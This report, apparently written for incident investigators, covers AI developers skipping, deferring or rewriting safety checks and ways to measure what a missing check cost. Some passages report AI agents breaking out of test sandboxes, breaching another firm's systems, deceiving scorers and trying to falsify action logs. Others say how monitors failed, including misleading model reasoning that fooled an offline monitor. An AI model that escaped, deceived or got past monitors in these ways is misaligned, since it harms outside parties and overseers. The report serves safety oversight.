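xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often under posts about something else entirely.

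In a statement the next day, xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke company policy, and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for changes to the instructions. This is an unusually clear case of an unauthorised bypass. xAI did not name the person or explain how they avoided the review. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

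xAI had an earlier warning in February, when users found a line in Grok's instructions telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. An investigator would want to know what xAI did to the review process between February and May.

At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds instructions to Grok. The next day Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI switched off its replies on X about 16 hours after the update. xAI said on 12 July that outdated code had made Grok too easily influenced by the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Staff experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and another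 that told it to reflect the tone of the post.

xAI did not say that anyone had evaded review this time. Nor did it describe any test of the update before it went live, so the statement leaves open whether staff skipped a test, ran one that missed the problem, or had none to run. The repairs xAI announced in May mostly concerned who could change the instructions, and an approved change can do as much damage as an unapproved one. Both of xAI's statements are short and come from the company at fault, which makes them weaker evidence than OpenAI's post-mortem.

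### Shortcuts with no known accident

In four other cases, there is evidence of a shortcut but not of a resulting accident. These cases give some indication of how often companies take shortcuts, but they cannot show that the shortcuts did harm.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is a fair answer for tests that run thousands of set questions, but a poor one for the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, which came from people exploring a model without knowing what they would find.

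Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had done safety testing. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking an international commitment on AI safety. The delay does not prove that the testing was late, and Google may only have been slow to publish.

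Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed one set of evaluations three days later than its own policy required. It judged the added risk to be minimal, which seems right, since three days is about 3% of the three months the policy allowed between evaluations. The policy revision that came with the disclosure extended that interval to six months. Only the three-day delay counted as a breach, but doubling the interval gives a problem far more time to go unnoticed.

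The oldest of the four cases is also the clearest bypass. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval, The New York Times reported in 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first disputed this, then acknowledged a small test. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, says OpenAI's directors felt that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not been forthcoming about matters including a breach of the safety board's protocols. That breach is probably the same episode.

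### What a six-week deferral costs

A three-day delay hardly matters for a test due every three months, but deferrals are often longer, and models keep improving in the meantime. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports, based on METR's measurements, that the length of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model "can complete" tasks of a given length if it succeeds at half of them.

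If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) during a deferral of d days. With a doubling time of four months (about 122 days), a six-week (42-day) deferral gives a factor of 2^(42/122), or about 1.27. A company that planned to test a model capable of eight-hour tasks would be testing one capable of roughly ten-hour tasks if it started six weeks late.

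| Deferral | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4% longer tasks | 8% | 17% |
| 6 weeks | 13% | 27% | 61% |
| 12 weeks | 27% | 61% | 160% |

*The eight-month and two-month columns are illustrative.*

The faster column may become relevant. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, an unchanged deferral policy written for the old pace would allow roughly twice as much untested progress on this scale, measured in doublings.

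The same formula gives a rough limit on how long a test can wait. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches task length L, and the last test measured length M. The model reaches the limit after T × log₂(L/M) days. If M is half of L, that takes T, or 122 days. If M is 80% of L, it takes 39 days, so the model would already need the stronger safeguards by the end of a six-week deferral. A manager asking to postpone a test ought to know how close the last result was to the limit.

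These figures describe a trend across many models. A single model in heavy training may gain much more than 27% in six weeks, and a finished one much less. A 27% increase in task length also doesn't mean a 27% increase in danger. The calculation is most useful for comparing proposed delays. An investigator who has actual test results from before and after the gap is better off using those.

### Rewriting the rule

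A company can also avoid breaching a release gate by rewriting the policy that sets it. A rewrite is easier to investigate than the gradual drift Rasmussen described, because it has a date, a text and usually a published justification.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

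The argument for this clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, yet still hinders legitimate users. This reasoning is sound for one model at one moment but works less well as a rule for the whole industry. If several developers adopt such a clause, one careless release can lead them all to relax their safeguards at once, and each company that lowers its standard gives the next a reason to follow. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

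In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Version 3.0 of the policy keeps a narrower promise. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario posted on LessWrong, quotes the part under which a company in the lead would "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. In the scenario, that duty lasts only until Anthropic has used up its lead.

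Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still holds a version of this view. He wrote in November that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first.

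The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* criticized the change as the removal of "a core safety commitment". The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports the view of Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, that Anthropic had always been too concerned with future catastrophes and was now dropping a "veneer of safety". On the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing in November, the Center for AI Safety joined scientists and technology executives in a statement that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026).

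A closer reading of the policy supports the more limited criticism that almost nothing in the new text would bind Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary fairly sympathetic to the company, makes this criticism and concludes that the policy's central principle is trust. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, adds that a second, weaker Anthropic framework has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied to Calvin by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

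Calvin is asking what Anthropic has to do, while Amodei is describing what it has done, so they are partly discussing different things. An investigator needs to know both, because past conduct is evidence of how managers tend to decide, but only a binding rule lets the investigator say that a particular decision was a breach. If a company rewrites its rules to require less, it will have fewer breaches on its record even if it behaves exactly as before.

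### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back in the second half of 2026, which is the best evidence that their release gates can block a release.

| Company | What it held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
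| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models | Safety measures need to keep up | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | Use of new frontier models to make later ones more capable | To slow AI's part in improving itself | 14 days per model |

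Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, lists the first pause among the week's news. The second lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both pauses were responses to a containment failure, either an accident or a near miss, but they were still firmer decisions than the restart of 7 July. Before it resumed training in October, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

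An evaluation appears to have stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled on 28 September. *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, from the small outlet Voice of Sikkim, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. If these accounts are right, a bad result on such a test can now block the company's most advanced model, as OpenAI promised in May 2025.

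The decision was easier in one respect because OpenAI had another new model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released the next day. A release gate restricts only customers' access to a model. OpenAI resumed internal use of its frontier models three days after the cancellation, and an investigator would want to know whether GPT-6.1 Astra was one of them.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He announced Anthropic's own measures in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he argued that the danger from AI depends on how developers build, test and hold back their models, and rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster.

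Anthropic moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

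The deferral formula can also estimate how much capability a company loses by waiting. At a four-month doubling time, a six-week delay would leave it with models capable of tasks about 21% shorter than it would otherwise have had by the same date. That is an upper estimate for Anthropic's delay, because the company can keep improving its existing models during that time. The 14-day wait would reduce task length by about 8%. Amodei wants a law that would extend the wait to 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, which would reduce task length by about 29 to 40%.

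Amodei's essay describes his company's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It also proposes that companies assess a frontier model's risks each time they begin to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it. This would address a large gap, because a test finished the day before a public launch satisfies a release gate even if staff have been using the model for two months. Investigators should compare the date of each test with both the first day of internal use and the launch date.

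Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the announcement at the end of November was not entirely new. The post still accepts that something did move, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. That seems fair, and the delay is probably real, but outsiders have only the company's word for its length.

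The cost of delaying launches is hard to judge. Amodei says that delays have been expensive, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of his essay. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delays as a serious loss, though it does not prove that they welcomed them, because index funds had to buy the stock that same day for unrelated reasons.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, five days after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He had led the writing of 12 safety reports, which OpenAI publishes with its major models, and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework.

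Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" when it now needs "something much closer to perfection the first time". He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

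According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The events of August and September support the second claim, but the first is harder to accept after July, when the company's agents spent days inside another firm's systems without its knowledge.

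Some OpenAI staff were more receptive. Joshua Achiam called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", and said that safety practices that had been adequate for the models of 2025 no longer were. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a massive success, and argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company learned this through it. Mowshowitz, who collected these responses, thinks Robinson is right about the culture, but that even the culture Robinson proposes would be inadequate for systems smarter than people.

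Miles Brundage, who regrets having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment, distinguishes between releasing a model to learn what can't be learned any other way and releasing one with "already-known flaws". In the second case, the company learns little and only ships sooner. The GPT-4o launch was a borderline case by that standard, since the testers had noticed something but could not say what it was.

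The case for releasing a model first and repairing it later depends on how much of the damage the company can reverse. After that launch, OpenAI found the problem within days and could restore the old version, although it could not undo what the new one had already told people. Nobody could reverse the theft of Hugging Face's private code. Damage has become harder to reverse as models have gone from answering questions to acting on other people's computers.

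Robinson's evidence has limits. In the passages that news outlets quoted, he describes a pace and an attitude but doesn't identify a particular test that managers cut short. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, although he said the decision to speak out was his alone. His account is good evidence of how the work looked to the person writing the safety reports, but to show that haste weakened a specific check, an investigator would need the planned and actual dates of the tests behind those 12 reports, and any messages in which someone asked for more time.

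## Testing whether the missing check would have prevented the accident

Proving that a company cut a test short or switched off a monitor does not prove that the check would have prevented the accident. A working monitor might have missed the problem, or raised an alert that came too late or that staff dismissed. In the invented example of the deleted customer records, the muted monitor was designed to detect mass deletions, but even unmuted it would not have raised an alert if the agent had deleted the records slowly enough to stay below the alert threshold.

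An investigator can run the missing check on records or a simulation of the accident to see whether it would have caught the problem. This method is called counterfactual replay.

### How to run a replay

1. Define the check as it stood at the time. This includes its version, its settings, the work it covered and the people who received its alerts.
2. Run it on the accident. The original records are usually enough for a monitor that only raises alerts. For a check that blocks actions, they are reliable only up to the first block, because events would then have taken a different course. The investigator needs a simulation of what came next or, for an AI model, has to restart the model from that point.
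3. Count catches and false alarms. The check also has to run on ordinary work from the same period, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every accident and still be useless.
4. Ask whether anyone would have acted on the alert in time. Records of earlier alerts show how quickly staff responded and how often they did nothing.

It is easy to leave false alarms out of this kind of test, but they affect how people respond to alerts. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. A monitor that caught all six but also flagged 1% of the harmless runs would have raised about 1,410 false alerts, so only about one alert in 236 would have been real. Staff who had already dismissed two hundred false alerts might well dismiss a real one.

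Anthropic reports that the first scan in its wider search flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for a second review, and that none of them revealed an equally serious new incident.

### Measuring how much the check mattered

The results of a replay can go into a simple measure:

(P(accident | check off) − P(accident | check on)) / P(accident | check off)

Here P(accident | check off) is the chance of an accident when the check is off. The result is the share of those accidents that the check would have prevented. Epidemiologists call this ratio the attributable fraction and use it to estimate, for example, the share of lung cancers among smokers that is due to smoking.

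In the earlier example with three independent checks, one fault in 100 got through when the monitor was off. Suppose, again for illustration, that the monitor detects 95% of such faults and staff act in time on 60% of its alerts. The monitor then prevents 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 of the accidents, and the chance of an accident with it on is 0.01 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.0043. The measure is (0.01 − 0.0043) / 0.01, or 0.57.

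The earlier calculation assumed that every detected fault was stopped, so switching off the monitor multiplied the escapes by twenty. With a 60% response rate, switching it off multiplies them by only 2.3. A better monitor would hardly help this company, because even perfect detection would raise the measure only to 0.60.

The measure assumes, among other things, that conditions are otherwise the same whether the check is on or off, but companies often switch checks off at busy times. If faults were twice as common at those times, a comparison of raw accident rates would give (0.02 − 0.0043) / 0.02, or about 0.79, and overstate the monitor's value.

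People and agents must also behave the same way with the check as without it. An engineer who trusts the monitor may take less care, and a blocked agent may look for another route.

Finally, the check must not cause accidents of its own. Uber worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, and other vehicles had already rear-ended its cars 25 times while the cars were in automated mode. If a check causes some accidents and prevents others, the measure gives only the net effect, which understates the chance that the check would have prevented a particular accident.

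The measure also provides no way to divide the blame. If correct permissions would have prevented 95% of the accidents and the monitor 57%, the percentages add up to more than 100% because either safeguard alone could have prevented some of the same accidents.

### Volvo's emergency braking

The effect of automatic braking is relatively easy to simulate because it doesn't depend on a person's response. Volvo simulated how the factory system that Uber had disabled would have reacted to Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. According to the NTSB, Volvo tried 20 versions of her movements, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on video from the car.

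In the simulation, the system detected from 50 metres (164 feet) away that she was on a collision path. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

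Volvo chose the versions to cover a range of possibilities, and some may have been much more likely than others, so this result does not mean that the system had an 85% chance of preventing the crash. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's pedestrian detection was meant for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have started.

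Volvo had an interest in a good result, but independent tests support its findings. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European safety programme Euro NCAP found that another Volvo with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, which is slower than the car in Tempe was travelling. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

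A standard XC90 is an imperfect comparison, however, because it has no self-driving software. If Uber had left Volvo's system on, that system and Uber's software might have interfered with each other. The tests are good evidence that Uber removed a valuable check without fully replacing it, but weaker evidence that the check would have worked in Uber's car as it was.

Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. But by then Uber's engineers knew which mistakes the old software had made. The result suggests that the repaired software would prevent a repeat of this crash, but an investigator can't use it to judge the checks available at the time of the crash.

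The NTSB's accounts of the two simulations include no count of false alarms. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased after it ended the one-second braking delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, and there is less need for sudden braking at those speeds.

### OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August 2026 would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI does not specify which activity would have triggered the alert, or when. Agents first reached an outside website about 76 hours before they first read secrets from Hugging Face's servers, so there was plenty of time for an alert.

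The claim about detection is plausible. OpenAI found that the agents were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the scorer, and that none of their observed attempts to falsify records of their actions had changed the logs that OpenAI's monitors read.

But the system in the claim is a revised and expanded version of the check that was missing in July. OpenAI had also become better at recognising this kind of behaviour while searching old transcripts, and it acknowledges having had "the benefit of hindsight". A fairer replay would run the June version of the monitor on the July transcripts, and on ordinary hacking tests to count the false alarms. OpenAI did not publish results for either.

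How on-call staff would have responded is harder to predict than whether the check would have detected the problem. They had let the run continue after the 27 June alert, and they could have done the same after a page in July.

OpenAI has changed the rule for responding to alerts as well as the monitor. Staff who receive a page are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers. These changes could matter more than the monitor. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor detects 90% of escapes. It would prevent 27% of the accidents if staff stopped the run after 30% of alerts, and 81% if they stopped it after 90%. A practice alert during a real hacking test would show which response rate is closer to the truth.

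Response speed was probably a smaller obstacle. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, so a day's warning would have been enough if they had decided to act.

OpenAI also tested three safeguards from its customer products:

- The classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of the test.
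- The standing instructions and software that surround its coding agent, Codex, reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level in preliminary experiments.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript OpenAI tried.

The instructions look like the most useful of these, because OpenAI could have added them and still run the test. But with so many agents, even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. It would leave about seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, and one agent that finds an opening can share it. Still, with so few agents willing to misbehave, the message board might never have attracted many participants. OpenAI could test this by giving the instructions to a large group of agents and running them together.

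All of these results come from the company whose safeguards failed. The outside review by Greenblatt and his colleagues examined the agents' behaviour, so nobody independent has confirmed what the monitor would have done.

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic's account is more informative because it includes a clear failure. The company ran several controls on transcripts from the first three incidents it had found in Irregular's test environments. It tested the cyber classifiers from its public products and "auto mode", a feature of its coding tool that checks each action before it runs. It also tested part of its offline monitoring, in which an AI model reviews transcripts afterwards. The table gives Anthropic's published results.

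| Control | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions only | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 50% of actions in the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident; no rate given |

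The classifiers appear to do best because a single flag ends the session. But when they could also read the task's instructions, they triggered before the model had done anything, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped a harmless test just as quickly. Anthropic therefore doesn't use the classifiers or auto mode in hacking tests, so the replay is better evidence of how they would protect the public than of what went wrong in the tests.

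For auto mode, Anthropic also restarted the models after a block to see what they would do. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which auto mode usually blocked again. Anthropic did not run enough tests to know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded, so the 66% block rate should not be read as the chance that auto mode would have prevented the accident. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user for approval, but an automated test may have no user to answer.

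The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most serious. The model's written reasoning gave a false picture of its situation, which misled the monitor. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, up from about 1%.

Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because the monitor flagged none of the internal research model's actions and caught that model only through its reasoning, where it had acknowledged the harm. On these results, a company that ran the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, although it would probably have had more false alarms.

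An offline monitor can help prevent the next accident, even though it cannot stop the run it is reviewing. Replaying the January incident, which Anthropic left out of these tests, might therefore be most useful. If the monitor had flagged that run, staff could have discovered the open internet connection about three months before the next known break-in.

Anthropic says its newest monitors, which stop a run when a model tries to leave its sandbox, catch these behaviours reliably, but it built them recently and gives no detection rate. Controls it had not designed for this kind of failure had mixed results, so some of the improvement may be due to hindsight. The claim is still believable because unexpected internet traffic is a much simpler signal than a model's intentions.

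Testing a finished monitor on an accident that its builders have not studied can reduce the effect of hindsight. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other developers can run monitors on it that they built before the transcript was released. METR has proposed that outside researchers assess the fixes. Those researchers could also choose which controls to replay and which ordinary runs to include, which OpenAI and Anthropic have so far decided for themselves.

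### Bypasses that led to nothing

A replay can show that a check would have caught one accident, but not how dangerous the bypass was in general. Investigators study accidents, so they see the bypasses that preceded accidents and miss those that led to nothing. This selection bias can make any common bypass look like a cause.

The same accident reports can give very different values of the measure, depending on how often the monitor was off across all runs. Suppose an AI developer has ten accidents in 10,000 runs, and the monitor was off in five of the accidents. If the monitor was off in half of all the runs, the accident rate was 0.1% with it on or off, and the measure is zero. If it was off in only 500 runs, the rate was 1% with it off and about 0.05% with it on, and the measure is about 0.95.

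Uber's roughly 50,000 earlier trips on the Tempe route do not show that switching off Volvo's braking was safe. Uber had no comparable set of automated trips with the braking on, so it could not use its records to measure how much difference the braking made. It might have learned more about the effect of removing the second operator, because it could have compared the number of late or missed interventions before and after that change, though it would have had to allow for software changes over the same period.

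Accident records also leave out cases where a check worked. If a monitor stops an agent in its first minute, there is usually nothing to investigate, and nobody counts the case as evidence for keeping the monitor on.

With data on uneventful bypasses, a developer could estimate both probabilities in the measure. It would need to know the number of runs, the kind of work and the number of ordinary faults for each period with a check on or off. Accidents are rare, so it could count near misses as well. It could then compare bypasses with similar work done under full protection, which would reduce the distortion from switching checks off at busy times. It could also find out whether short bypasses are safer than long ones and whether compensating measures help.

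Even a long record without accidents is only limited evidence that bypassing a check is safe. If n independent bypasses have caused no accidents, the accident rate per bypass, p, could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. This bound comes from setting the chance of seeing no accidents, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for p. After 300 bypasses without an accident, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a company that muted monitors 1,000 times in a year should expect about ten accidents that year.

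## Controlling bypasses, deferrals and restarts

Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical plants also run with some of their safety equipment out of service. Their regulators set the rules for this in advance, often including time limits. AI developers still write most such rules themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote many of theirs in 2026.

### Rules in aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants

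An airliner can legally take off with certain defects. For each type of aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master minimum equipment list of items that may be out of order. Each airline bases its own list on the master list and can make its version stricter but not more lenient. Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the airline's list has to work.

Each item on the list has a repair category. Airlines have three days to repair a category B item, ten for C and 120 for D, not counting the day somebody records the defect. Category A items have individual limits. The FAA can let an airline extend B and C limits, but the airline must report each extension within 24 hours. Many items also require a compensating measure, such as an extra inspection or a change in how the crew flies the aircraft. Staff label the defective item so that nobody relies on it,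 whereas the status page in the earlier invented example showed a muted monitor in green. Airlines must also consider how several defects could interact. The captain can refuse to fly an aircraft even if the list allows it.

Nuclear plants have shorter limits for their most important equipment. A typical American pressurised-water reactor has two duplicate sets of emergency cooling pumps. If one set is out of service, the operators usually have 72 hours to restore it, or they must shut the reactor down. If both sets are out, they have one hour to begin the steps towards a shutdown.

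Chemical plants in the United States have to follow a procedure called management of change. Before altering a hazardous process, an employer must set out in writing the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The procedure also covers temporary changes, and the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England shows why it should. Staff there had replaced a cracked reactor vessel, one of six in a chain, with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people.

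An aircraft or reactor has to stop operating if the time limit runs out. In the invented example, the agents kept running and the monitor stayed off until a customer complained. AI developers can copy the requirement to stop more easily than the specific limits, because aviation and nuclear limits draw on decades of experience with similar equipment. A developer's first limits will be guesses, so they should be short.

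### A register of missing checks

A developer can apply these rules by keeping a register of every check that is off or overdue. Each entry lists the check, the work that continues without it, the reason, one owner, an expiry time and a compensating measure. As with the aviation list, a check must stay on unless the company has approved it for bypassing. The software that mutes a monitor should require an entry number.

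**Automatic restoration.** When an entry expires, software turns the check back on or stops the work. Someone then plants a harmless fault to confirm that the check works. Software can't restart a procedural check, such as a weekly review, so it should suspend the work that depends on that check.

Each bypass or deferral should need approval from its owner and a second person. The owner usually wants the work to continue, so the second approver should be someone who will not miss a target if the work stops. Extending a bypass or deferral should require approval from someone more senior than both of them, or managers may renew it indefinitely.

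The US nuclear regulator's guidance suggests a way to limit how long a check stays off. Analysts multiply the increase in the yearly chance of core damage by the length of the outage in years, and treat a result below about one in a million as small. A developer could apply the same method to the earlier example of three independent checks. Suppose two ordinary faults occur each week and the company accepts 0.01 extra escapes per bypass. Switching off the monitor adds 0.0095 escapes per fault, or 2 × 0.0095 = 0.019 a week, so the bypass can last 0.01 / 0.019 of a week, or about 3.7 days.

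| Check off | Extra escapes per fault | Longest bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's review | 0.0045 | 7.8 days |
| Monitor | 0.0095 | 3.7 days |
| Both | 0.0995 | 8 hours |

*All figures are illustrative.*

Two bypasses that are each acceptable for several days are acceptable together for only one working day. Teams that approve their own bypasses would miss this, which is a good reason to keep one register for the whole company. A simpler rule is to keep at least two checks working against each serious kind of harm, ensure that those checks share no software, login or team, and stop work if only one is left.

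Before the work starts, the owner lists the conditions for stopping it as events that someone can observe, such as "any connection to an outside address". The person on call can also stop the work for reasons not on the list, just as a captain can refuse an aircraft.

Before a restart, the team reproduces the original failure on a copy of the old system, then shows that the repair blocks it. Other people and models then look for other routes to the same failure, because agents may look for them too. Someone who did not make the repair approves the restart.

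A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that escape is unlikely. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, three early attempts to reach the internet failed. Even if the attempts were independent, three attempts that each had a 63% chance of success would all fail about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that 1,200 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing an escape, testers would need about 70,000 failures in a row. Only automated testing can provide that many, and if the testers are copies of one model, they may all overlook the same route.

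### A hacking evaluation without classifiers

Here is an entry for an invented company that wants to measure a new model's full hacking ability.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Check off | Classifiers that block hacking requests |
| Work that continues | One hacking evaluation of an unreleased model |
| Reason | Blocked requests would hide the model's full ability |
| Owner | The evaluation lead, by name |
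| Second approver | The head of security |
| Start and expiry | Monday 09:00 to Thursday 18:00 UTC |
| Compensating measures | Sandbox with no route to the internet; live monitor of reasoning, actions and network traffic; written limits on targets; a person on call who can stop the run |
| Tests before the start | Try to reach an outside address; plant a violation for the monitor to catch; confirm that the tasks are solvable |
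| Checks that must stay on | Sandbox, network block and monitor |
| Conditions for stopping | Any outside connection; messages between agents that should be separate; ten minutes without a signal from the monitor; a severe alert that nobody can show to be false within 30 minutes |
| Restoration | Access to the unfiltered model ends at expiry; staff confirm that the classifiers block a test request |

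Among the compensating measures, the sandbox restricts what the agents can reach, the written limits define what they may attack, and the monitor is a backup if either of those fails. The "ten minutes without a signal" condition requires the monitor to send regular messages confirming that it is running.

Every hacking evaluation needs an entry like this, so staff will be tempted to copy the last one. They can reuse the wording but not the test results, because a sandbox that had no route to the internet a month ago may have one now.

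### An evaluation postponed by two weeks

In a second invented entry, an outside test is late for a respectable reason.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Check overdue | Outside test of hacking ability, due 2 March |
| Work that continues | Training, and use of the model by staff |
| Reason | The contractor's sandbox failed its isolation test |
| Owner | The head of evaluations, by name |
| Second approver | The head of safety |
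| New deadline | 16 March, 18:00 UTC |
| Last result | 20 January: 60% of the task length at which the company requires stronger safeguards |
| Compensating measures | A shorter in-house test every week; 50 staff users instead of 300; no access to customer data |
| Conditions for stopping | An in-house result above 90% of the limit; any attempt to leave a sandbox |
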